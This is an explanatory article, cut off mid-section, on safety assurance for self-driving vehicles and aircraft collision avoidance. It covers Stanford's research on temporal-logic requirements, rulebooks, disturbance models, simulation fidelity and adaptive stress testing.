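# Safety assurance for self-driving vehicles and robots, and Stanford's research on it

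## What has to be shown, and who at Stanford works on it

Safety assurance for self-driving vehicles and robots means finding out whether a machine that moves among people on its own is safe enough to use, and producing evidence that someone outside the design team can check. The methods come from aviation, software testing, statistics and mathematical logic. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, some from mathematical proof, and some from the machine's record in service.

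A driving system meets more situations than anyone can write down, and a good one fails in very few of them. An engineer who rides along for a day without incident learns almost nothing about a failure that occurs once in a million miles. According to *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), road tests also come late in the design cycle and expose people to the risk that engineers want to rule out. The results become outdated too, because they concern the software version that the engineers tested, and the company may release a new one the next month.

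A mathematical proof would settle the matter if anyone could write one for the whole car. It would need an exact description of the cameras, the neural networks that interpret their images, the tyres, and every person who might step off a kerb. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review by researchers at Stanford and NASA, explain why nobody has such a description. Machine learning produces components whose failures can be subtle enough to escape notice, and the surroundings are random and hard to model. ("Cyber-physical" is their word for software that interacts with physical machinery over time.)

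Engineers usually split the work into verification, which shows that a system meets its written requirements, and validation, which shows that it serves its intended purpose where people will use it. For example, a car that yields to everyone on marked crosswalks passes verification if that is the requirement, but it may still fail validation in a town where people cross wherever they like. Assurance is the justified confidence that results when both succeed.

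### A car approaching a crosswalk

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h), 40 metres before a crosswalk where a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The system under test is whatever the engineers are evaluating. Here it is the driving software together with the car's sensors and brakes, but it could be the pedestrian detector alone. Everything else is the environment. A disturbance is anything uncertain that acts on the system, such as the pedestrian's next step, an error in the measured distance, or a wet patch that lengthens the braking distance. The state is the positions and speeds at one instant, and a trajectory is the sequence of states in one run. A failure is a trajectory that breaks a stated safety requirement, which here is that the car must not hit the pedestrian.

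Corso and colleagues point out that almost the same requirement concerns the car and the pedestrian together, so nobody can check it by examining the car alone. They therefore treat the car and its environment as a single system. Once the engineers have fixed the software, the simulator and the starting state, only the disturbances can vary, and each sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ leads to one trajectory $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. The engineers can then look for failures by searching through sequences of disturbances.

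If the simulator runs for five seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, and the pedestrian can stand, walk or run at each step, there are already $3^{50}$ possible sequences, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, without counting sensor noise or a second pedestrian.

Any claim about this car is limited by its operational design domain, which is the roads, places, weather and speeds in which its designers intend it to operate. A result for dry daylight does not carry over to snow. The claim is also limited by how much the engineers know about the inside of the system. A black-box method only runs the system and observes what it does, while a white-box method uses its internal structure, such as the weights of a neural network. Engineers often treat a system as a black box even when they own the source code, because knowing the code of such a large system does not help them reason about it.

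If the engineers draw 300 runs at random from their model of how pedestrians and sensors behave, and the car passes all 300, they can state at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1%, though not that it is zero. This is because a car with a 1% failure probability would have only a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, chance of passing them all. The 1% limit is a confidence bound, which means it is computed from data by a procedure that is right in a stated share of repetitions, here 95%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, and on real roads the same arithmetic leads to very large mileages. The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that the model is right. If the simulated pedestrians never run, for example, the bound does not apply to a street where people do.

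### Can it fail, how, how often, and can anyone prove that it never does?

Sampling-based methods, as the Stanford researchers call them, run the system many times to answer three different questions, and people often confuse the answers.

Falsification is the search for any disturbance sequence that makes the system fail. A safety requirement states that some bad event never happens, so a single counterexample refutes it. Falsification is a useful test in aviation because engineers can hope to find no failures, but for a car in a city, failures are too easy to find. At 12 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the crosswalk car needs 18 metres to stop. It will hit a pedestrian who steps into its lane 15 metres ahead unless it has already slowed down. Anthony Corso, then executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, told Stanford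 HAI that in urban driving "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash".

The second task is therefore to find the most likely failure. This requires a probability model $p(\mathbf{x})$ of the disturbances, built from data or expert judgement. The search is for the sequence of disturbances with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$ among those that end in failure. In that sequence, the detector might miss a pedestrian for half a second, a defect an engineer can fix, while the pedestrian walks at an ordinary pace rather than sprinting out at the worst possible moment.

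It is still only one failure. Thousands of others, each a little less likely, may together account for most of the danger, and a regulator or insurer will want the total. This is the failure probability, the chance that a run ends in failure under the stated disturbance model:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ breaks the requirement}\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a failed run and 0 for a safe one, and the expectation averages it over runs drawn from $p(\mathbf{x})$. When failures are rare, estimating this average by plain repetition often takes billions of simulations, according to Stanford HAI's *Transportation and AI* (2020), which introduces a podcast with the Stanford aerospace professor Mykel Kochenderfer. The available software lagged behind the theory, at least for a while. Corso said in 2022 that only two of the nine validation tools in the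 Stanford and NASA survey did anything beyond falsification.

Formal methods aim to prove that a system never fails under stated assumptions. For the crosswalk, the assumptions might be that the pedestrian moves at no more than 2 metres per second, that the distance error stays within half a metre, and that the brakes deliver their rated force. A successful proof then covers all of the infinitely many disturbance sequences within those limits, including those that no simulation sampled. It does not cover a child on a scooter moving at 4 metres per second, because that is faster than the assumed limit. Formal methods also often scale badly because they have to account for every possible execution, and Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for them.

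Black-box testing scales better but doesn't provide the guarantee. Random runs from the disturbance model yield a confidence bound, as with the 300 crossings. A search algorithm that looks for failures and finds none doesn't yield such a bound by itself, because its runs are not a random sample. Corso argued that confidence grows the longer such a search goes on without finding a failure, which seems right, but the Stanford AI Lab's summary of the survey for general readers listed how much it grows as an open problem.

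### The Stanford groups

Stanford does much of this work through its Center for AI Safety, part of the School of Engineering. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* lists three co-directors. Kochenderfer heads the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which studies decision-making in air traffic control, drones and automated cars. The laboratory also produces much of the research on searching for failures and estimating their probability. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist, leads an automated reasoning group, which writes programs that prove or refute mathematical statements, including statements about what a neural network can output. Grace Gao works on navigation and on the safety of systems that depend on it.

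Among the affiliated faculty, Marco Pavone and his Autonomous Systems Lab do the most closely related work. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective industry partners, lists his work on reachability (computing which states a vehicle can get into), control barrier functions (mathematical conditions that keep a controller inside a safe region) and conformal prediction (a statistical technique for putting error rates on a model's predictions). Somil Bansal trains neural networks to do reachability computations that would otherwise be too large. Mac Schwager directs the Multi-robot Systems Lab, and Dorsa Sadigh studies robots that interact with people. Many of the other affiliates work on language models, fairness or health, which have little to do with vehicles.

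Some of the money comes from companies with an interest in the results. The self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics is a core member of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, Ford is among the Center's sponsors, and Pavone also holds a research post at NVIDIA, which sells computer chips for automated driving. At the top membership tier, a company pays $300,000 a year and, according to the Center, helps faculty define flagship research projects. The Center also commits to sharing the results of member-funded research with the public and releasing software as open source. Company funding doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, but it is a reason to look for independent tests of claims that depend on someone's choice of scenarios.

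### Why aircraft came first

Kochenderfer worked on aircraft before he worked on cars. His early research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, before he came to Stanford, led to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), an onboard system that tracks nearby aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre to the pilots when a collision threatens. Its predecessor, TCAS II, follows rules that people wrote. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, a short technical description, explains that the designers of ACAS X instead wrote a probabilistic model of what can go wrong, such as a pilot not responding or a surveillance error, and had a computer work out the best advice for each situation.

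A system built that way is hard to check, because a reviewer can read a rule and object to it but can hardly do the same with the output of a large optimisation. The project also supplied nearly everything that a validation problem needs. It had a probability model of the disturbances and a failure that anyone can compute, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. These failures were rare enough to make naive simulation wasteful. Researchers tried out search methods on ACAS X that they later applied to cars. A neural-network version for drones, ACAS Xu, became a standard test case for proofs.

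Unlike most academic work on safety, the approach has also been through regulatory review. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air transport, adopted provisions for ACAS X in March 2022, to apply from 3 November that year, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. After an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, US accident investigators recommended for the first time that the Federal Aviation Administration make ACAS X mandatory, The Air Current reported.

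The ACAS X precedent probably carries over only partly to street driving. A few numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft, while a junction may hold a dozen people and vehicles that all react to each other. ACAS X also advises a pilot who is already flying the aircraft, whereas a driverless car has no human driver.

### The course and the textbook

Sydney Katz, a postdoctoral scholar at the Center, now teaches this approach in a winter-quarter course, listed as AA228V or CS238V depending on the department. According to Stanford University's catalogue entry, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, students begin by fitting a model of the world, checking it and writing down the property the system should have. They then study falsification and failure probability, and end with formal methods such as reachability analysis. The examples come from air traffic control, autonomous systems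 and self-driving cars.

Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Robert Moss wrote the accompanying textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*. It covers much the same topics and adds runtime monitoring, software that watches the system in operation and warns or triggers a fallback. The book uses "validation" broadly, to include proofs that a stricter usage would call verification. The authors released a free preprint in 2025. A bookseller lists the printed edition, from MIT Press, at 442 pages with a publication date of about 10 November 2026.

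In *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments*, a 2025 Stanford University interview, Kochenderfer said he wrote the book because he worried that people would come to depend on AI systems before anyone properly understood them. He said engineers can always run more simulations but have no hard guarantee that the underlying model covers everything, and that a coarse or unrealistic model can make a system look far safer or far more dangerous than it is. He advised following simulations with a limited deployment, as the robotaxi company Waymo did in San Francisco, and using what the cars encounter there to correct the model.

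## Writing the safety requirement and modelling the world

A computer can check whether a simulated car hit a pedestrian, but a yes-or-no check gives the same result for a car that stops ten metres short and one that misses by ten centimetres. To compare two software versions, or to steer a search towards failures, engineers need to know how close each run came to breaking the requirement. They also need a simulated street to run the car in, and the accuracy of every number they compute depends on how well the simulation matches a real street.

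### Requirements in signal temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing how things change over time. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2023), a review of work on automated driving, describes how researchers in control and robotics adopted methods first used to check computer programs and digital circuits, and now specify driving behaviour in temporal logic.

The version that engineers commonly use for vehicles is signal temporal logic (STL), which handles measured quantities such as distance and speed. Its smallest statement is that some function of these quantities is at least zero, for example $d - 2 \ge 0$ for a distance $d$ of at least 2 metres. "And", "or" and "not" combine such statements, and further operators place them in time. "Always", written $\Box$, requires a statement to hold at every moment of an interval, and "eventually", written $\Diamond$, requires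 it to hold at some moment:

$$\Box_{[0,5]}(d \ge 2) \qquad\qquad \Diamond_{[0,3]}(v \le 1)$$

The left formula requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian for five seconds. The right one requires the car's speed $v$ to fall to 1 metre per second or less at some point in the next three seconds. The ban on near mid-air collisions in the aircraft work is also an "always" formula, defined using two separation distances.

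A specification usually needs both operators. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates invariant goals, which a machine must always respect, from transient goals, which it reaches and then sets aside. Invariant goals alone don't ensure progress, because a car can keep its distance from pedestrians by never leaving the garage.

Robustness turns each formula into a number. For the smallest statements it is the margin, so $d \ge 2$ has robustness $d - 2$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. The temporal operators extend this over an interval:

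$$\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\,t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\psi, t') \qquad \rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\,t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\psi, t')$$

If the measured distances to the pedestrian are 5, 3.1, 2.4 and 2.9 metres, the margins over 2 metres are 3, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is 0.4 metres. If the third reading had been 1.7 metres, the robustness would have been −0.3 metres and the run would have failed. For the braking rule, speeds of 9, 6, 2.5 and 0.4 metres per second give margins of −8, −5, −1.5 and 0.6. "Eventually" takes the maximum, so the robustness is 0.6 metres per second and the car passes the test.

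Engineers can leave this arithmetic to software, such as the open library described in *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), but writing the right formula is harder.

### What the robustness number leaves out

The 0.4 metres in the example is the same whether the car was moving at walking pace or at 12 metres per second at the closest point, and whether it was that close for an instant or for a minute. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the related criticism that scores taken straight from the logic capture only the worst case.

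Engineers can fix the first defect by including speed in the formula. If the required distance is 2 metres plus half a metre for every metre per second of speed, a car 2.4 metres away meets the requirement at 0.5 metres per second, with a margin of 0.15 metres. At 12 metres per second, it falls short by 5.6 metres.

A subtler problem is that the choice of units can change which requirement appears tighter. If a car keeps its distance with 0.4 metres to spare and stays under the speed limit by 0.3 metres per second, "and" returns the smaller number, 0.3, so the speed limit appears tighter. In kilometres per hour, the same speed margin is about 1.1, so the distance requirement appears tighter, even though the car drove identically. Corso and colleagues note that quantities with large values can dominate robustness in this way, and that rescaling them requires knowing their ranges, which engineers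 may not know in advance.

Robustness also leaves out timing. A car may clear a pedestrian by 3 metres but would have hit her if she had set off half a second earlier. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, therefore propose measuring how large a combined shift in space and time a trajectory can tolerate. These limitations make robustness a poor measure of harm, but it can still be a good guide for a search, which mainly needs the direction in which danger increases.

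### When the rules conflict

A single formula also makes every requirement binding, but a car sometimes has to break one rule to keep another. If a box falls off a lorry ahead and there is no room to stop, the car must either hit the box or cross a double solid line.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a way to handle such cases. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli developed it into a fuller framework, published in IEEE Transactions on Robotics in February 2026. A rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns each completed run a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The designers choose a score that still makes sense when the car has to break the rule. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds the car spends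 above the limit, and for collisions with people, the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

The designers then order the rules. They can rank one rule above another, rank two equally, or leave a pair unranked. Run $x$ is at least as good as run $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. This ordering of runs has no cycles, so if run A beats run B and B beats run C, then C cannot beat A.

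The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which engineers multiply each score by a weight and add the results. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Wongpiromsarn objects that this makes safety one more thing to trade off, and that the trade-off is hard to see afterwards because all the scores have been combined into one number.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a dilemma that can be used to test the objection. A car travelling at 15 metres per second is 25 metres from a group of pedestrians on the pavement ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to do so if the car slows down, because they think it is yielding. The collision score is the squared speed at impact, averaged here over what the pedestrians might do. Collisions rank above lane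 keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. Traffic flow and comfort are not ranked against each other.

| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone steps out | Collision | Lane keeping | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake gently | 1% | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep speed, move over 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

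Gentle braking, which sounds prudent, has the worst collision score, because it invites people into the road without slowing the car much.

With equal weights, the sums are 0.225, 3.52, 27.25 and 1, so the car keeps its speed despite the risk. If the engineers multiply the collision score by five, moving over has the lowest sum, at 1 against 1.125 for keeping speed. But if erratic pedestrians are then found to be ten times rarer, the car goes straight on again under the same weights. Whatever finite weight the engineers choose, the car will stay in the middle of its lane if the probability of hitting a person is low enough.

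The ranked rules, applied without any tolerance, give a different answer. The collision rule eliminates the first two manoeuvres, the lane rule eliminates moving over, and the car brakes to a stop. It would do so beside every group of people on every pavement, which nobody would put up with. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a risk measure $\rho$ (the average, the worst case or something between them) and a threshold $\gamma$, and counts only the excess:

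$$r_{\text{risk}} = \max\{\rho(r) - \gamma,\; 0\}$$

If the designers tolerate a 1 metre deviation from the lane, moving over becomes the best choice. If they tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, keeping speed does. (The figures are illustrative. A car that accepted that chance ten times a day would hit someone about every hundred days.)

So the ranking still relies on the numerical judgement that critics dislike in weighted sums, but it puts that judgement into one threshold per rule, where a regulator can see it and object to it. That seems a real improvement. A rulebook can still leave out a rule that matters. Wongpiromsarn took the example from an incident in Romania, where a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. None of her four rules covers oncoming traffic, which is why moving over looks like such a minor violation.

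Who sets the order of the rules is a political matter. Slutsky suggests that the law fix a few top priorities and let manufacturers rank the rest. A theorem by Censi and colleagues supports this division of labour. They proved that adding priorities between unranked rules, or adding new rules at the bottom, never reverses a strict preference in the original rulebook.

The law would still have to decide some uncomfortable cases. One of the 2019 rulebooks makes the car hit an obstacle in its own lane rather than cause a crash for which it would be at fault. The rulebook's designers liken this ordering by blame to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules about safe distances. A different society might order the rules by harm instead. Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli acknowledge in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*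 (2024) that nobody yet knows the exact structure of the hierarchy.

### Fitting and checking a disturbance model

Wongpiromsarn invented the percentages in the dilemma for illustration. In a real assessment, engineers fit such percentages to data where they can.

To fit a disturbance model, engineers choose a family of probability distributions and then find the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. For example, they could compare the pedestrian detector's distance readings with accurate laser measurements and fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the errors.

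Suppose that 99% of the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, while the other 1%, perhaps from moments of low sun, follow one with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A single bell curve fitted to all the errors has a standard deviation of about 0.22 metres and appears to fit very well over most of its range. But it gives the chance of an error above 1 metre as about one in 140,000, when the true chance is about one in 315.

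The standard check is to set aside some of the data before fitting and compare the model's predictions with it, especially in the tails. In 10,000 held-back readings, the fitted curve predicts 0.07 errors above 1 metre, but the engineers would find about 32, so they would notice the mistake. This check has the same limit as the 300 simulated crossings. If some kind of error never appears in 10,000 independent readings, the 95% upper bound on its rate is still about 3 in 10,000, and the failures people worry about may be far rarer.

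A model can also be right about individual readings but wrong about how they follow one another. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and each miss is independent of the last, the chance of missing five given frames in a row is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. But whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame usually hides her in the next. If a miss follows a miss 80% of the time, the chance is $0.1 \times 0.8^4$, about 4%. The overall miss rate is 10% in both models, so checking frames individually cannot distinguish them. At ten frames per second, five missed frames make up the half-second gap that might cause the crosswalk car to brake too late.

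Errors like these directly affect the failure probability, because it is an average over the disturbance model. If the crosswalk car fails only when the distance error exceeds 1 metre, the single bell curve makes it look more than 400 times safer than it is. Running more simulations does not correct this, because it reduces only the sampling error. Falsification is less sensitive to these errors, because it depends only on which disturbances are possible. The most likely failure depends on the disturbance model as much as the failure probability does.

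### Log replay, reactive traffic and learned worlds

The pedestrians in the dilemma also responded to the car by stepping out more often when it slowed down. A probability model can express this by making the probability of each disturbance $x$ depend on the current state $s$, written $p(x \mid s)$. Whether a simulation includes this response depends on how its builders represent the other road users.

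In log replay, engineers record a real drive, then replay everyone else's movements while the new software controls the car. The other road users' behaviour is real, but they can't react to what the car does. If the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the van behind may drive straight into it, though a real driver would probably have avoided the collision. Replay can also hide danger. On Wongpiromsarn's street, recordings made at a steady speed would show someone stepping out once in a thousand passes. Replaying them with software that brakes gently will still show one in a thousand, while Wongpiromsarn's model predicts ten. Replay is therefore most trustworthy when the new software drives much as the recorded car did.

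Reactive traffic models give each road user a rule for responding. The Intelligent Driver Model, a common choice, computes a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. These simulated drivers brake for the car under test, which removes the false collision with the van. They may be too well behaved, since a formula for ordinary car-following leaves out drivers who are looking at their phones. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic imitate a wider range of behaviour, but the recordings contain few crashes for them to learn from.

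Replay and reactive models often pass the positions of other road users directly to the planning software, so the cameras and the detector are not tested. To test them as well, engineers can rebuild a street in three dimensions from recorded camera and laser data and compute what the sensors would have registered from a slightly different position. The images tend to be convincing near the recorded path and worse further away, where the reconstruction software has to fill in surfaces that no sensor recorded. Engineers still have to choose between replay and a reactive model to move the road users in the rebuilt street.

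A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next sensor images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It simulates both appearance and behaviour, and it can generate scenes that nobody recorded. Its mistakes can accumulate from frame to frame; for example, a pedestrian may walk behind a parked van and never reappear. If the network produces only images, it gives no exact distance for an STL formula to check, so engineers have to estimate one with a second program that makes its own errors. The network also may not provide the probability of a particular disturbance, which the search for the most likely failure requires.

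The best type of model depends on the test. A reactive model may be enough to test how a planner merges into traffic. Testing the detector in low sun requires realistic images, but often doesn't require reactive pedestrians.

### Do simulated miles count?

Sceptics reply that a billion simulated miles are worth nothing until someone shows that the simulator predicts what happens on a road. Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, agrees that the value of simulation depends on whether virtual cases "remain predictive of real driving behaviour". Liu's evaluation takes place in simulation, so it cannot show that they do. The sceptics seem right to object to quoting simulated mileage as though it were road experience.

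Engineers can measure the link by running the same software through the same situations in the simulator and on a test track, then comparing the outcomes. Simulated results can correlate perfectly with track results and still give the wrong failure rates. For example, if three software versions fail in 2%, 4% and 8% of track tests but in 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of simulated ones, the simulator ranks the versions correctly but understates their failure rates tenfold. A company could use that simulator as it is to choose between versions, but a regulator who wants a failure probability would first need to use the paired tests to correct the simulated scores.

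Comparing the simulated failure rate directly with track tests becomes impractical once failures are rare, because the tests would have to produce some. Engineers then have to compare quantities they can observe in every run, such as stopping distance, the closest approach to a pedestrian and the detector's miss rate at each range. Agreement on these makes the simulated failure rate more believable, but the rate is still an extrapolation. Agreement on dry asphalt also doesn't show that the simulation is accurate on ice.

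Much of simulation's value comes from finding specific failures that engineers can check on a real car, rather than from mileage, and this is the best reply to the sceptics. When a search in simulation finds that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian who emerges from behind a van, engineers can recreate the scene on a track with a dummy. If the real car fails too, the failure is confirmed, however crude the simulator was. If it brakes, they have learned where the simulator is wrong. A simulation that finds no failures gives them nothing to recreate, so the sceptics' demand for a measured link still fully applies there.

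## Searching simulations for failures

Engineers must find a failure before they can recreate it on a test track, but nearly all random simulations of a good system end safely. A search can use robustness, the margin by which a run meets or violates a requirement, to move toward failures.

Falsification then becomes a minimisation. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the sequence of disturbances and $f(\mathbf{x})$ the trajectory it leads to, the search looks for

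$$\min_{\mathbf{x}}\; \rho(f(\mathbf{x}))$$

and any negative value is a failure. Suppose the crosswalk car passes 3 metres from the pedestrian in one simulated run and 1.5 metres from her in another, in which she set off slightly earlier. The search program keeps the second run and tries small changes to it, such as a still earlier start or a larger error in the measured distance. It only has to run the simulator and read off the robustness, so it works on a black box.

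But the failure with the lowest robustness is the most extreme one that the disturbances allow. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the self-driving car's lane at the last moment, which no driving software could avoid. Engineers have more to fix when the search finds the most likely failure instead.

Two sequences of sensor errors can cause the same crash but differ greatly in probability. Suppose the crosswalk car hits the pedestrian whenever its distance readings are off by a total of five standard deviations over five time steps. Either one error of five standard deviations followed by four perfect readings or five errors of one standard deviation each would cause a crash. If the errors follow a bell curve, the logarithm of a sequence's probability drops by half the sum of the squared errors, measured in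 standard deviations. That drop is 12.5 for the single large error and 2.5 for the five small ones, so the five small errors are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. An engineer might also recognise them as a sensor that slightly overestimates distance for half a second.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding that most likely failure. Lee, then at NASA, developed it with Kochenderfer and others for ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system. The goal is the sequence of disturbances with the highest probability among those that end in failure:

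$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Trying every sequence is hopeless, so Lee and colleagues turn the problem into a series of decisions. A second program, the adversary, plays against the system under test. At each time step it observes the state of the simulation, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. Its action is to choose the next disturbance. The simulator moves forward one step and the adversary receives a reward:

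$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The third line penalizes unlikely disturbances more than likely ones. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence gets the highest total reward. In the second line, $d$ is the miss distance, usually the closest approach during the run. It guides the adversary early in the search, when every run is still safe and the reward would otherwise not distinguish a near miss from an uneventful drive. The fixed bonus $R_E$ must be large enough that causing a failure always gives a higher total reward than not causing one. Once the adversary can cause a failure, a more violent crash adds no reward, so it can only increase its reward by making the failure more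 likely.

Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial which actions bring a high total reward, can then train the adversary. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial runs. The ACAS X prototypes were compiled programs whose internal state could not be read or set from outside, so the adversary instead controlled the simulator's random number generator through its seed, the number that starts it. A given seed always produces the same disturbance, so replaying a list of seeds returns the simulation to exactly the same point.

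Each simulated run starts at the root of the tree. At every point the search either tries a new seed or follows the known seed $k$ with the highest value of

$$m_{h,k} + c\,\sqrt{\ln(n_h)\,/\,n_{h,k}}$$

where $h$ is the list of seeds so far, $m_{h,k}$ is the average reward that followed this choice in earlier runs, $n_h$ counts the visits to this point, $n_{h,k}$ counts how often the search chose seed $k$ there, and $c$ sets how much it explores. The square root is large for choices that the search has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early. A further rule limits how fast the tree branches. With the settings for ACAS X, a point with 100 visits has about 25 branches. When the run leaves the known part of the tree, the search adds a new point, picks random seeds until the run ends, and updates the averages along the path. It also keeps a record of the best run so far.

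Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network that takes the state and outputs a probability distribution over disturbances. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-reward disturbances more likely. An advantage over seeds is that the network produces similar disturbances in similar states, while consecutive seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated ones.

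### Aircraft and crosswalks

Lee and colleagues first searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, both equipped with ACAS X. The starting positions came from a model fitted to US radar data, restricted to situations likely to become dangerous. Simulated pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three, and the adversary controlled the rest of their flying. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters, while random sampling with the same computing time found none. In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft.

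The 18% is not a failure probability, because the encounters began in dangerous positions and the adversary chose how the pilots flew. Some of the failures are also less likely in reality than under the disturbance model. In one group, a pilot in level flight suddenly climbs or dives towards an aircraft that is about to pass. Real pilots get a traffic alert well before that point, which the simulator left out.

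With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and one group of these revealed a design defect. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In these encounters, all three aircraft got conflicting messages and received the same advisory, and none gained vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this defect, which suggests that the method can find real defects without hints about where to look.

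To compare ACAS X with the older TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators on the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for making one system fail while the other kept the aircraft apart. They did this from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of the 27,000 runs, and TCAS alone failed in 39. Runs from the same start resemble each other, so the number of starts is probably the better count. By that count the difference is wider, with 10 starts for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Large random-sampling studies also found fewer failures with ACAS X. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions fell from 4.4 per 10,000 with TCAS to 3.6 with ACAS X.

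The 28 runs show a tradeoff behind ACAS X's better average performance. It alerts later than TCAS, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to the certification case.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at up to 25 miles per hour. The car followed a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula, which treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stay behind and ignored anyone still off the road. At each step the adversary set six numbers per pedestrian, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the pedestrian's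 measured position and speed. The adversary's score fell by 10,000 points if a run ended without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian. Each disturbance also lowered the score slightly more the further it was from the average.

In one of the three scenarios, the adversary barely had to intervene. A pedestrian who started further back and walked at an ordinary pace was hit because the car did not react to her until she was in the road. Koren and colleagues blame the car and suggest making it detect pedestrians beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the adversary steered a pedestrian into the car's path. They blame the pedestrian for those collisions and concede that they don't show how to improve the car. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of responsibility, a problem the designers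 of rulebooks also faced.

Deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than tree search in all three scenarios, with total rewards of −62, −1.7 and −52 against −131, −38 and −161 (higher is better). Part of the gap arises because tree search, which searches over seeds, cannot set the sensor noise to exactly zero. Koren and colleagues also report that deep reinforcement learning needed far fewer simulator steps, for example 800,000 instead of 491 million in the first scenario. The claim about speed is weaker than it looks, because their tree-search figure is the average for one search multiplied by 100, to allow for repeating the search until one can trust the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million steps in the first scenario and only 18,500 in the easiest one, where deep reinforcement learning still took 800,000.

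### From the most likely failure to all of them

A search for a maximum returns only one answer. If a pedestrian can cause a collision by stepping out from the left or, slightly less often, from the right, an adversary that maximises its reward will learn only the left-hand version, a problem researchers call mode collapse. An engineer who fixes that failure may believe the problem is solved when almost half of these collisions can still happen.

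Sampling avoids this. Instead of asking for the single most likely failure, the engineers ask for a random draw from all failures, in proportion to how likely each one is. This is the failure distribution:

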